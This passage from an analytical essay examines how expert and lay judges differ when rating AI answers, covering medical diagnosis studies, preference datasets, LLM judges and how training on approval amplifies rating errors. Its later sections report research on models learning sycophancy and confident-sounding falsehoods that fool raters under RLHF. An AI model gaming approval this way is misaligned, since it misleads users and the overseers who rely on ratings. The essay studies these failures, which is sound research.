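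The physicians may well have been harder to mislead, but their steady accuracy is weak evidence for it. They started at 11.5%, so they could lose at most 11.5 points, while the lay group could have lost nearly 70. A physician could also replace one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis without changing the accuracy score. The lay task had only two options, so anyone who switched to the model's wrong answer had to give up the right one, which lowered the score.

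They also failed to use much of the model's good advice. With its help, their first answer was right about 33% of the time. The model was right in about 79% of their cases, so copying it every time would have more than doubled their score. A person who gives little weight to a model's advice will seem resilient when the advice is wrong, but will also miss correct answers.

A fairer test of expertise compares the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, quotes Xu on why. An expert can check the model's explanation against existing knowledge, whereas a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence.

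One of the measures behind this comparison is unreliable. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they gave right answers only on cases that the model also got right. If the model got two cases wrong, a physician who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would also get both wrong 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. If the students started out less accurate than the physicians, the measure would exaggerate how much they deferred. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%), though less severely.

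*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and accounts of it differ on how explanations affected physicians. Columbia DBMI emphasises that their accuracy held steady against convincing bad advice, while Zewe writes that they did best with the prediction alone. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the figures behind both accounts: physicians gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 2025 preprint, the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 21 points worse with an explanation to 4 points better, so the results don't show that explanations harmed physicians' accuracy.

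Written explanations helped physicians know when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without help from the model. But among lay people, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the model was wrong.

When physicians saw the model's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who counted as deferential rose by 19 points, although the order made no difference to final accuracy overall. Expert judges who label a model's outputs also normally read the answer before forming a view. A developer who wants a doctor's independent opinion could ask for a diagnosis before showing the model's answer.

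### Answers to patients' questions

Xu and colleagues measured how far explanations changed people's minds. Shekar and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, instead collected ratings, so their study is closer to the labelling of preference data. They asked 300 lay people to assess answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health service had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the others. Physicians had graded the model's answers as high or low in accuracy.

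The lay judges could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. Many also said they were likely to act on the inaccurate advice, including by seeking medical care they did not need.

These ratings partly reflected accuracy, since lay judges rated the accurate AI answers clearly above the doctors' answers but did not do so for the inaccurate ones. A reward model trained on the ratings might learn to prefer a good AI answer to a bad one. For someone deciding whether to take a medicine, the danger of the bad answer matters more than this ranking, and the model would learn very little about that danger because lay judges considered the bad answer about as good as a doctor's.

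Physicians were also biased, rating the AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source. Lay judges trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had given them. As with wine prices and labels on poems, an expert-lay gap in ratings of labelled answers could come from the two groups' attitudes to AI, so both groups should rate the answers without knowing the source.

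Physicians' grading was also the standard of accuracy in this study. It is a reasonable standard for most questions of medical fact, but it couldn't have revealed a case where the lay judges were right and the physicians were wrong.

### Each group misses something

A small experiment in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) shows how experts can overlook a fault that lay people notice. The researchers asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various AI models. In the medical part, each model had to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Participants saw the region of the image that had supposedly led to the model's prediction, and a score for how faithfully this explanation described what the model was doing.

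The researchers had invented the models, regions and scores, so they could vary the region (medically relevant or irrelevant) independently of the score (very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05). In their recommendations, the doctors favoured models that seemed to use the right part of the lung, whatever the score. The students tended to follow the score, though not all of the results for students were statistically significant.

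Han and colleagues then reversed the roles by teaching the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones. The students now based their trust on whether the highlighted region made sense, and the doctors tended to rely on the score. When both groups learned to tell monarchs from another species, both behaved like experts. A short lesson was enough to change what people checked, so the pattern doesn't seem specific to medical training.

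Only part of the expert behaviour that Han and colleagues call a bias looks like a mistake. When the region is irrelevant and the score is high, the model is relying on the wrong region. The doctors were right to reject such a model, and the students who trusted it missed the fault. When the region is relevant but the score is low, the explanation of the model is plausible but untrue. The doctors believed explanations of this kind, while the students noticed the problem.

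The samples were small. In one analysis, Han and colleagues kept only the lay participants who had misclassified all four images, which someone guessing between two options would do one time in 16. Still, it is plausible that an expert who reads a familiar conclusion might approve the reasoning because it agrees with what they already believe, and this could easily affect ratings of written answers.

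### Preferred answers and safe answers

Expert judgments can also conflict with each other. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues) analysed ratings from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate medical language models. In 18,685 comparisons, 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries chose the better of two answers without knowing which of 13 models had written each one. They also scored answers on several criteria from −2 to +2, where a negative score meant the content was unsafe, misleading or inadequate.

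Some models that clinicians often preferred still failed at substantial rates on harmfulness and accuracy. The failures also varied by medical specialty, so a model with a good overall record could be risky in one field. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that a preference ranking should not replace a safety assessment.

This can happen even if no one is careless. Suppose model A's answers score +2 on 90 questions and −2 on the other ten, while model B's score +1 on all 100. Clinicians who always choose the higher-scoring answer will prefer A in 90% of comparisons. A also has the higher average score, 1.6 against 1.0, but it gives all ten harmful answers. A pairwise comparison records only which answer won, not how bad the loser was, so a reward signal built from comparisons penalizes a dangerous answer no more than a slightly clumsy one.

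If experts and lay judges both preferred A, comparing their preferences would not reveal this problem. A small gap between the two groups' overall preferences therefore does not guarantee safety, even when the experts are competent and can see the harmful content.

Researchers who study medical AI seem to measure clinicians' preferences more often than safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies from the clinician's perspective, found 18 that explicitly measured whether clinicians preferred having explanations and six that measured safety. Fourteen of the 18 reported a positive effect on preference. Two of the six reported a positive effect on safety, and two reported a negative one.

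Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, report what looks like an even sharper conflict. They trained language models on more than 8,000 fertility treatment records from a Chinese hospital. One model learned to imitate the records through supervised fine-tuning. A second started from the first and was trained further with reinforcement learning. Doctors then reviewed 100 cases blind, choosing the best of three plans for each case: one from each model and the one the hospital had used.

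The doctors chose the imitation-trained model's plan in 51.2% of cases and the reinforcement-trained model's plan in 26.2%, although the reinforcement-trained model had the higher average accuracy on the automatic test. Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that better scores don't always bring more clinical trust.

The difference in accuracy is very small, though, at 77.14% against 76.69%, and it varied by task. The reinforcement-trained model was better at choosing the type of treatment and making the initial diagnosis, while the imitation-trained model was better at choosing the drug regimen and slightly better at setting the starting dose. The doctors saw no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. On average, they gave the imitation-trained model slightly higher marks for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08) and for the feasibility of its plans (4.21 against 4.09).

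The automatic test used the hospital doctors' original plans as its answer key, so a model counted as accurate when it matched them. In the blind review, doctors preferred those plans in only 22.7% of cases, the lowest share of the three. If the reviewers were right, a model could score lower for suggesting a better plan than the one on record. Determining which plans were better would require data on outcomes such as pregnancies and complications, which neither the test nor the review measured.

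The most troubling result is that the doctors found hallucinations (invented content) more often in the model they preferred, in 18.6% of its outputs compared with 15.0% of the other model's. The difference is modest, but it is in the same direction as the MOOVE results. A clear and practical plan can win an overall comparison even when the same judges have recorded faults in it.

### When no test can settle it

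In mental health, developers often have no biopsy or reliable record to consult. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI answers. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability to 0.525, which is still only fair by the usual standards.

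The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous subjects. On the five-point scales, ratings deviated from the panel's average by 0.598 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that might support self-harm, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. The paper's detailed results show slightly more disagreement, 0.602, over answers that might reinforce hallucinations, although its abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the highest. The differences between subjects are modest, so the psychiatrists did not agree well about ADHD either.

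Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning whether an answer was clear about the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. According to interviews, they differed because the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

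Almost all of this disagreement therefore came from one rule about disclaimers. A developer could satisfy the stricter psychiatrist by adding a disclaimer to every answer, and could test whether it makes distressed people more or less likely to seek help. Calling a lay judge wrong for siding with either psychiatrist would make little sense.

Asking experts about each quality separately, as Coyne proposes, does not guarantee separate judgments. The psychiatrists' ratings of the severity and likelihood of possible harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the two questions produced nearly the same answer. One psychiatrist's ratings of empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, and that psychiatrist seems to have formed one overall impression. Another psychiatrist, whose ratings of the same qualities had a correlation of 0.05, seems to have treated them as unrelated.

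Jafari and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. Those clinicians could usually meet the patient, while the judges of a chatbot's reply see only text. But the psychiatrists seem to have applied their own standards consistently, unlike the wine judges who gave the same wine different medals.

### What lay judges know better

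Patients can tell better than doctors whether an explanation makes sense to them, since a doctor may not notice which words patients don't know. If lay judges find an answer less clear than doctors do, the developer should take the lay view seriously.

But lay judges sometimes think they have understood an explanation when they haven't. Xu and colleagues suspect that a fluent account of a diagnosis creates an illusion of understanding, because it tells a complete story that links what people can see to a conclusion. The review of medical imaging studies describes one in which clinicians, too, often misjudged how well they understood AI outputs.

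A better test would have lay readers use the explanation. After reading an answer about a medicine, they could write down how much they would take, when they would take it, and which symptoms would send them to hospital. A pharmacist could then mark their responses against the correct instructions. The responses would show what the text conveyed to lay readers, which the pharmacist could not determine alone, and the pharmacist would supply the facts. An answer could still score highly for clarity and be wrong, as with the easily understood advice to discharge the patient with melanoma.

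Lay judges also know more than experts about what they would do next. One of the psychiatrists worried that a technically safe reply could be so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. Doctors can guess at that reaction, but people who might use such a service can report it, and a developer can observe whether they continue the conversation or contact the help the reply suggests. However, willingness to follow an answer shows that it is persuasive, which is valuable only if the answer is right, and the lay people in Shekar and colleagues' study were also willing to follow inaccurate advice.

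Patients have authority over some choices even when they know less than the doctor. Fertility treatment can fail, costs money and is emotionally hard, and two people with the same test results may reasonably make different decisions about whether to continue. A specialist can estimate the chance of success and the risk of complications, but the patient should decide whether that chance is worth the expense and distress. If a specialist rated the more aggressive plan higher, that would not show that a patient who preferred the gentler one had made a mistake.

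## Preference datasets rated by both experts and crowd workers

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons of answers to everyday requests, where no biopsy or hospital record can show which answer is better. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how often experts and lay judges disagree about such answers in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison, choosing answer A, answer B or a tie.

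The dataset's creators were studying which comparisons are worth sending to people, and they assumed that judges within a group would agree. But Jha found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons.

### Unanimous pairs

When a group has only two judges and they disagree, it has no majority, so an analyst needs a rule for choosing its label. Jha's main analysis avoids such rules by using only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons, including cases where only one group called a tie. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, the reversal rate.

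Jha also tried several rules for labeling split pairs on the full dataset. For example, the rule "A, then B, then tie" gives a split pair whichever of its two labels comes first in that list.

| Rule for split pairs | Different labels | Opposite winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Call them ties | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
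| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

If one expert chooses A while the other expert and both crowd workers choose B, the rule in the last row makes the experts' label A and the crowd's label B. This counts as a reversal even though three of the four judges agreed. The rule also never records a tie when a group's two judges disagree, so it produces as many winners as possible and many reversals between the experts' labels and the crowd's.

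The 2.5% and 9.2% figures describe the same set of about 265 comparisons. If a split vote within a group counts as a tie, the two groups can pick opposite winners only when both are unanimous. The 265 comparisons are 9.2% of the 2,885 where both groups were unanimous, and 2.5% of all 10,461. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because judges are more likely to be unanimous on easy comparisons.

### How much is random error

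Random error alone could produce a reversal rate of 9.2%. Suppose every judge, expert or not, has a two-thirds chance of choosing the better answer and a one-sixth chance each of choosing the worse one or calling a tie. Two judges would then agree half the time, as MultiPref's experts did. The expert pair and the lay pair would both be unanimous on 25% of comparisons. On those, the two pairs would give different labels 20% of the time and name opposite winners 10% of the time, which is close to Jha's figures.

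Other patterns of error would produce fewer reversals. If all judges agreed on a quarter of the comparisons and picked one of the three labels at random on the rest, two judges would still agree half the time, but only 5.6% of the unanimous comparisons would be reversals. Jha's rate would then be evidence of a real difference.

MultiPref contains the data for a better test, which uses the comparisons where two of the four judges chose A and two chose B. If expertise makes no difference, the two experts should agree with each other in a third of these comparisons. A share well above a third would show a gap between experts and crowd workers. Jha does not report this count.

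Jha found that the groups disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality (51.4%) as when they were close (48.1%). Random error should matter less when one answer is clearly better, so this is some evidence against random error as the explanation. But the figures depend on a tie-breaking rule because they include split pairs, and a much better model can still give a worse answer to a particular prompt.

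Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, gives more reason for caution. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected human votes on answers to its 80 two-part questions. Jha compared the votes of the benchmark's authors with those of the experts they recruited. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group was lay, yet they chose opposite winners almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did.

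### Why the ranking of models did not change

Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by win rate, once using the experts' labels and once using the crowd's, and got the same order both times. A win rate averages thousands of comparisons, so labelling errors that favour a model on some prompts can offset errors that count against it on others.

The differences did not cancel completely. Switching from experts to the crowd changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so at the rate of disagreement Jha found, random error alone would give a standard deviation of about 1 point. The larger spread is better evidence that the two groups really differ than the reversal rate is, though the difference is small.

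The ranking also stayed the same partly by luck. Two neighbouring models swap places if switching judges changes the gap between their win rates by more than its original size. Jha estimates that this change has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbours were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha repeatedly resampled the dataset's comparisons and ranked the models again, the experts' and the crowd's rankings differed in 28% of the samples.

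A larger ranking fits more models into the same range, so the gaps between them are smaller. For evenly spaced models, Jha calculates that switching judges has a 28% chance of changing a ranking of six, an 86% chance with ten and a 99.97% chance with 20. Jha trusts this calculation because its result for six models matches the 28% from resampling. However, that result assumes gaps of 4 points, and using the six models' real gaps in the same formula gives about 61%. The match therefore seems to be a coincidence, and the figures for larger rankings are rough. If the shifts were half as large as Jha estimates, the chance of a change would still be about 99% for 20 models but only about one in three for ten.

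### Why a reward model is more exposed

A reward model scores individual answers, so labelling errors that cancel out in a win rate can still distort its scores. Suppose crowd workers wrongly prefer model X's answer about a drug interaction and reject its correct answer about a tax deadline. X's win rate stays the same, but the reward model learns to favour the medical mistake and penalise the correct tax answer. A stable ranking of models is therefore no evidence that the labels are safe to train on.

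Jha did not train a reward model and presents this point as a conjecture. The harm from the reversals would depend on whether they come from random error or from a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers.

Developers often collect only one label per comparison, so they cannot see when experts and crowd workers disagree. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how reward models can learn the strength of preferences, imitates this practice by randomly drawing one of MultiPref's four labels for each training example. When the experts all prefer one response and the crowd workers all prefer the other, the reward model learns from whichever label was drawn.

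The finished reward model gives little warning that judges disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small differences in score could identify the MultiPref comparisons that divided judges. Their ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 and 0.44, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer scored higher, at 0.615, but it would still miss many disputed comparisons.

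### Which group LLM judges resemble

Developers often justify using an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with human labels. Jha tested whether that figure depends on which humans supplied the labels. Three open-weight models judged a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons twice, with the order of the two answers reversed the second time. The agreement figures in the table cover only comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict both times.

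| LLM judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference (points) | Winner reversed when order changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 | 23.7% |

All three agreed more with the crowd, and the differences are statistically significant, but they are less secure than they appear in the table. Over the whole sample with the method Jha chose in advance, the differences were only 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero. An earlier run of Qwen3.6-27B on half as many comparisons also missed the threshold Jha had set.

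Jha first attributed the lean towards the crowd to noise in the labels. If that were right, a more consistent judge should lean further towards the crowd, because less noise would obscure the difference. Instead, the more consistent the judge, the less it leaned, so Jha withdrew the explanation. But three judges would fall in that exact order by chance one time in six, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the trend is only weak evidence against the noise explanation. Jha also suggests that these models may have learned crowd tastes from crowd workers' labels in their own training, but had no training records to check this.

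Other studies found LLM judges closer to the more trained group. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had a company's trained annotators and members of the public label the same 209 comparisons. The two groups gave the same label 70% of the time and picked opposite winners 4.5% of the time. On 85 comparisons chosen because the groups disagreed, an AI judge based on GPT-4 matched the trained annotators 64% of the time and the public 44%. The company's annotators were trained in labelling, but not necessarily in the subjects of the answers.

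LLM judges may agree more closely with experts when asked about a specific fault. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined when AI replies to people describing their troubles on Reddit endorsed the poster's own account of events, for instance by agreeing about who was to blame. Two LLM judges with a detailed scoring guide agreed fairly well with two clinically trained raters on endorsement (weighted kappas of 0.63 and 0.65). Lay raters with a simplified version of the guide agreed less well (0.41), and their majority vote caught only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters marked. The test covered just 60 replies, and the trained raters agreed with each other only modestly (0.40).

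The lay raters found replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed the writer's account more often. A reward signal based on helpfulness ratings would therefore do little to discourage endorsement. Chi and colleagues do not establish whether endorsement should be discouraged. They did not measure harm, and they note that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be appropriate.

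Before using an LLM judge in place of experts, a developer should compare it with experts in the subject, because good agreement on general questions evidently does not guarantee good agreement on specialist ones. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of MT-Bench votes, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. But *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports that dietitians agreed with an LLM judge's overall preferences only 68% of the time and clinical psychologists 64%.

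If a judge that leans towards the crowd replaced the experts in the comparison, it would also make the expert-lay gap look smaller than it is. Small technical choices can matter more than this lean. One of Jha's judges gave the same verdict just 47.2% of the time when only the required answer format changed.

### How expert an expert must be

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared two levels of expertise by having five specialists judge long research reports written by AI systems. For the level the study calls near-expert, the specialists picked existing questions in or close to their field. For deep expertise, they wrote their own questions on subjects they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The study therefore compares largely the same people on different questions.

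The specialists then reviewed 151 cases in which they had disagreed with an LLM judge about whether a passage was relevant. They could keep their own view, adopt the judge's or call the disagreement subjective, and they often saw the judge's reasoning first. They kept their view about equally often in both conditions (15% to 17% of the time), but they adopted the judge's view significantly more often on the looser questions (p = 0.004) and called the disagreement subjective more often on their own questions.

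This fits the finding that medical students relied on a diagnostic model more than physicians did. The p-value is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that 151 decisions by five people about 20 reports are independent. Adopting the judge's view is not always a mistake, since its reasoning may have included something the specialist had missed.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts. The judge's overall scores matched the specialists' preferences in 65.0% of 60 comparisons on the looser questions and 57.3% of 75 comparisons on the specialists' own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On relevance alone, the judge agreed with the specialists more often on their own questions (54.7% against 43.3%), so the conclusion is plausible but not well established.

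Even broadly educated judges may defer to a model. Zheng and colleagues counted their 58 labellers as experts because most were graduate students. When these labellers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

MultiPref has a stricter standard for expertise. According to *ResponseRank*, its experts held a graduate degree in the relevant domain. But a chemist with a doctorate in polymers could meet that standard and be only a near-expert on a question about drug metabolism. If near-experts miss some of what specialists would notice, MultiPref probably understates the gap between lay judges and specialists.

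### Who was right

None of Jha's figures show which group judged better, because neither dataset has an independent check. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) comes closer to providing one. It describes a public website where users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The researchers took 160 votes on GPT-4-Turbo against each of two weaker models and had graduate students judge the same answers blind, checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with each other on 79% to 90% of comparisons and with the users on 73% to 83%. The researchers attribute most of the difference to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

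That is evidence of unseen errors, but spotting them may not have required expertise. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and were told to look things up. Ordinary users with the same time and instructions might have found many of the same errors, in which case paying lay judges to check facts would be cheaper than hiring specialists.

Few datasets allow even Jha's comparison. PRISM assigns one person to each conversation, so no two judges rate the same answers. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, originally included only combined scores. Zhang and colleagues have since released its individual ratings, but they all come from crowd workers.

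Researchers could still use MultiPref to learn more about why its expert and crowd judges reverse each other. The judges also rated truthfulness separately from helpfulness and harmlessness, so researchers could check whether the groups reverse each other on facts or only on overall preference. Specialists could also fact-check the roughly 265 comparisons in which each group was unanimous but the two groups preferred opposite responses. At the pace of the Chatbot Arena students, that would take one person between 13 and 22 hours.

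## What happens when models are trained on approval

In the studies discussed so far, people judged wines, poems and answers that already existed. When a developer trains a model on people's approval, their judgments also determine what the model writes next, so a modest disagreement between lay and expert judges can become a large one.

### How selection widens a gap

The simplest way to use approval is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose lay and expert scores each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, so an answer with a lay score of z has an average expert score of 0.6z. If the developer always keeps the answer that lay judges like best, its average scores are:

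| Answers written | Lay score | Expert score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The judges' opinions don't change as N grows, but when the developer keeps one of 100 answers, the expert and lay ratings of that answer differ by one standard deviation. A developer who looked only at the lay score would overestimate the improvement by two-thirds.

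Reinforcement learning widens the gap in the same way. If the reward is the lay score and a penalty of strength τ discourages drift from the starting model, training raises the average lay score by 1/τ and the average expert score by 0.6/τ. Setting τ to 0.4 therefore has about the same effect as keeping the best of 100.

Lay scores also predict expert scores less well at the top of the range. Among the 1% of answers that lay judges rate highest, the correlation between lay and expert scores is only about 0.23, because these answers have similar lay scores but their expert scores still vary widely.

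Experts would still prefer the selected answers to random ones. The average expert score rises at every step, so under these assumptions training on lay approval improves overall quality, though inefficiently. One aspect of quality can still get worse. If factual accuracy had a correlation of −0.2 with the lay score, keeping the answer with the highest lay score out of 100 would lower accuracy by half a standard deviation while the experts' overall score went up.

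### When quality falls

The experts' overall score can fall only if the correlation is negative from the start or the straight-line relation breaks down at high lay scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine the second possibility in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treating a measured score as the true goal plus an error. If the error is independent of the goal and follows a bell curve, the correlation between the score and the goal stays positive but slowly shrinks towards zero as the developer becomes more selective.

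The result changes if huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, and more common than outstanding outputs. The highest scores then come mostly from errors, and past some point the goal falls as the score rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for such cases. If the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, it is safe to keep about the top half of the outputs, but no smaller share. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. For a correlation of 0.6, their formula gives a share above 100%, so no amount of selection would be safe.

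Errors in a score do the most damage when they are largest on the worst outputs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which maximising the score drives the true goal to its lowest possible value.

Language models could plausibly produce this pattern. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a persuasive falsehood and get a lay score of 4 and an expert score of −2, while the other 98% behave as in the table. Keeping the answer with the highest lay score out of four raises the average expert score to about 0.41. With 16 answers, the average is only 0.21, because 28% of the time at least one contains a persuasive falsehood, which nearly always wins. With 100 answers, it is −1.5. The correlation between lay and expert scores across all the answers would still be positive, about 0.37, and a test on 50 random answers would include no persuasive falsehoods more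 than a third of the time.

A developer can check for this kind of problem one trait at a time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, the trait is positively correlated with exp(reward/τ), the weight that training gives each answer. Under light training, sycophancy increases when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase it, as in the example of the 2%.

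Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake for each question, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. An average over all the questions could easily hide this difference.

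### Confident wording

Lay judges may well reward assertiveness too much. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the raters. Crowd workers marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a subset of the answers themselves, as stand-ins for experts. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

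| Wording | Crowd workers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the wording grew more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowd workers found fewer. The crowd workers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones.

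The researchers' figures are rough. They checked 300 answers across five styles of wording, about 60 per style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to around two answers. They also knew what they were testing. But neither problem could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but this doesn't explain why the crowd found more.

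Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. If the bell-curve model applied here, keeping the highest-rated of 100 answers would raise assertiveness by 1.7 standard deviations, whether or not the answers were more accurate. Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that training has this effect. At a given quality rating, a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than a model trained on preference scores in another way, but the two models also differed in many other ways. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides more direct evidence, reporting that human raters approved more wrong answers after a model was trained on human approval.

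### Scattered errors and shared errors

Every preference dataset contains some wrong labels, and reward models can tolerate many of them if the errors are random. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) took about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, swapped the winner and loser in a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. For a small reward model, this gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped. For a larger one, it halved at 32.6%.

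The standard test of a reward model measures how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on this test fell by only 0.9 percentage points, because swapping labels can shrink the gap between two scores without changing which is higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 80% of judges prefer answer A, its score is 1.39 above B's. Swapping a random 20% of the labels cuts A's share to 68% and its lead by nearly half, to 0.75, but A still scores higher, so the test still counts the pair as correct.

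Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but the damaged model's own score kept rising as the number of answers grew. The highest score in any set tends to rise as the set grows, so a rising reward is no evidence that the answers are getting better.

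Errors shared by a whole group of judges should do more harm than scattered ones if they are tied to some feature of the output. In a set of 1,000 comparisons with many labels each, 20% of the labels might be wrong. If the errors are scattered evenly, the better answer still wins every comparison by 80% to 20%. If instead all the judges are fooled in the same 200 comparisons, where the worse answer sounds more confident, the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer in those cases. It may also learn that confidence is good in general. Training then makes confident answers more common, so a mistake that affected a fifth of the original comparisons affects a growing share of new answers. At worst, scattered errors make selection useless, as in Wu's test with half the labels swapped, but shared errors can make it favor worse answers.

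Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) similarly argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that working under the same stressful conditions could shift all judges' preferences in one direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data showing that it occurs.

Some errors that judges share do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on ratings with two kinds of artificial noise. A systematic shift in how raters used the scale hardly affected performance, but random errors lowered it. The score on a standard benchmark was 0.804 with random errors in 25% of the labels and 0.757 with errors in 50%. Reward models learn only the differences between answers, so lay judges who rate every answer higher than experts do should cause little trouble, unlike lay judges who are more generous to confident answers.

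The effect of label errors also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, swapping those on the closest comparisons nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those on the clearest ones left it largely intact. MultiPref's 9.2% reversal rate is below both of Wu's halving points, but that is not very reassuring if the reversals cluster on one kind of answer.

None of these experiments used errors shared by a real group of judges, so the case that shared errors are worse depends mainly on the arithmetic. Shared errors would also be harder to detect in practice. Wu tested the reward models on labels with no artificial errors, but a developer's test labels usually come from the same pool of judges as the training labels. A reward model that had learned the judges' shared mistake would then score well by reproducing it.

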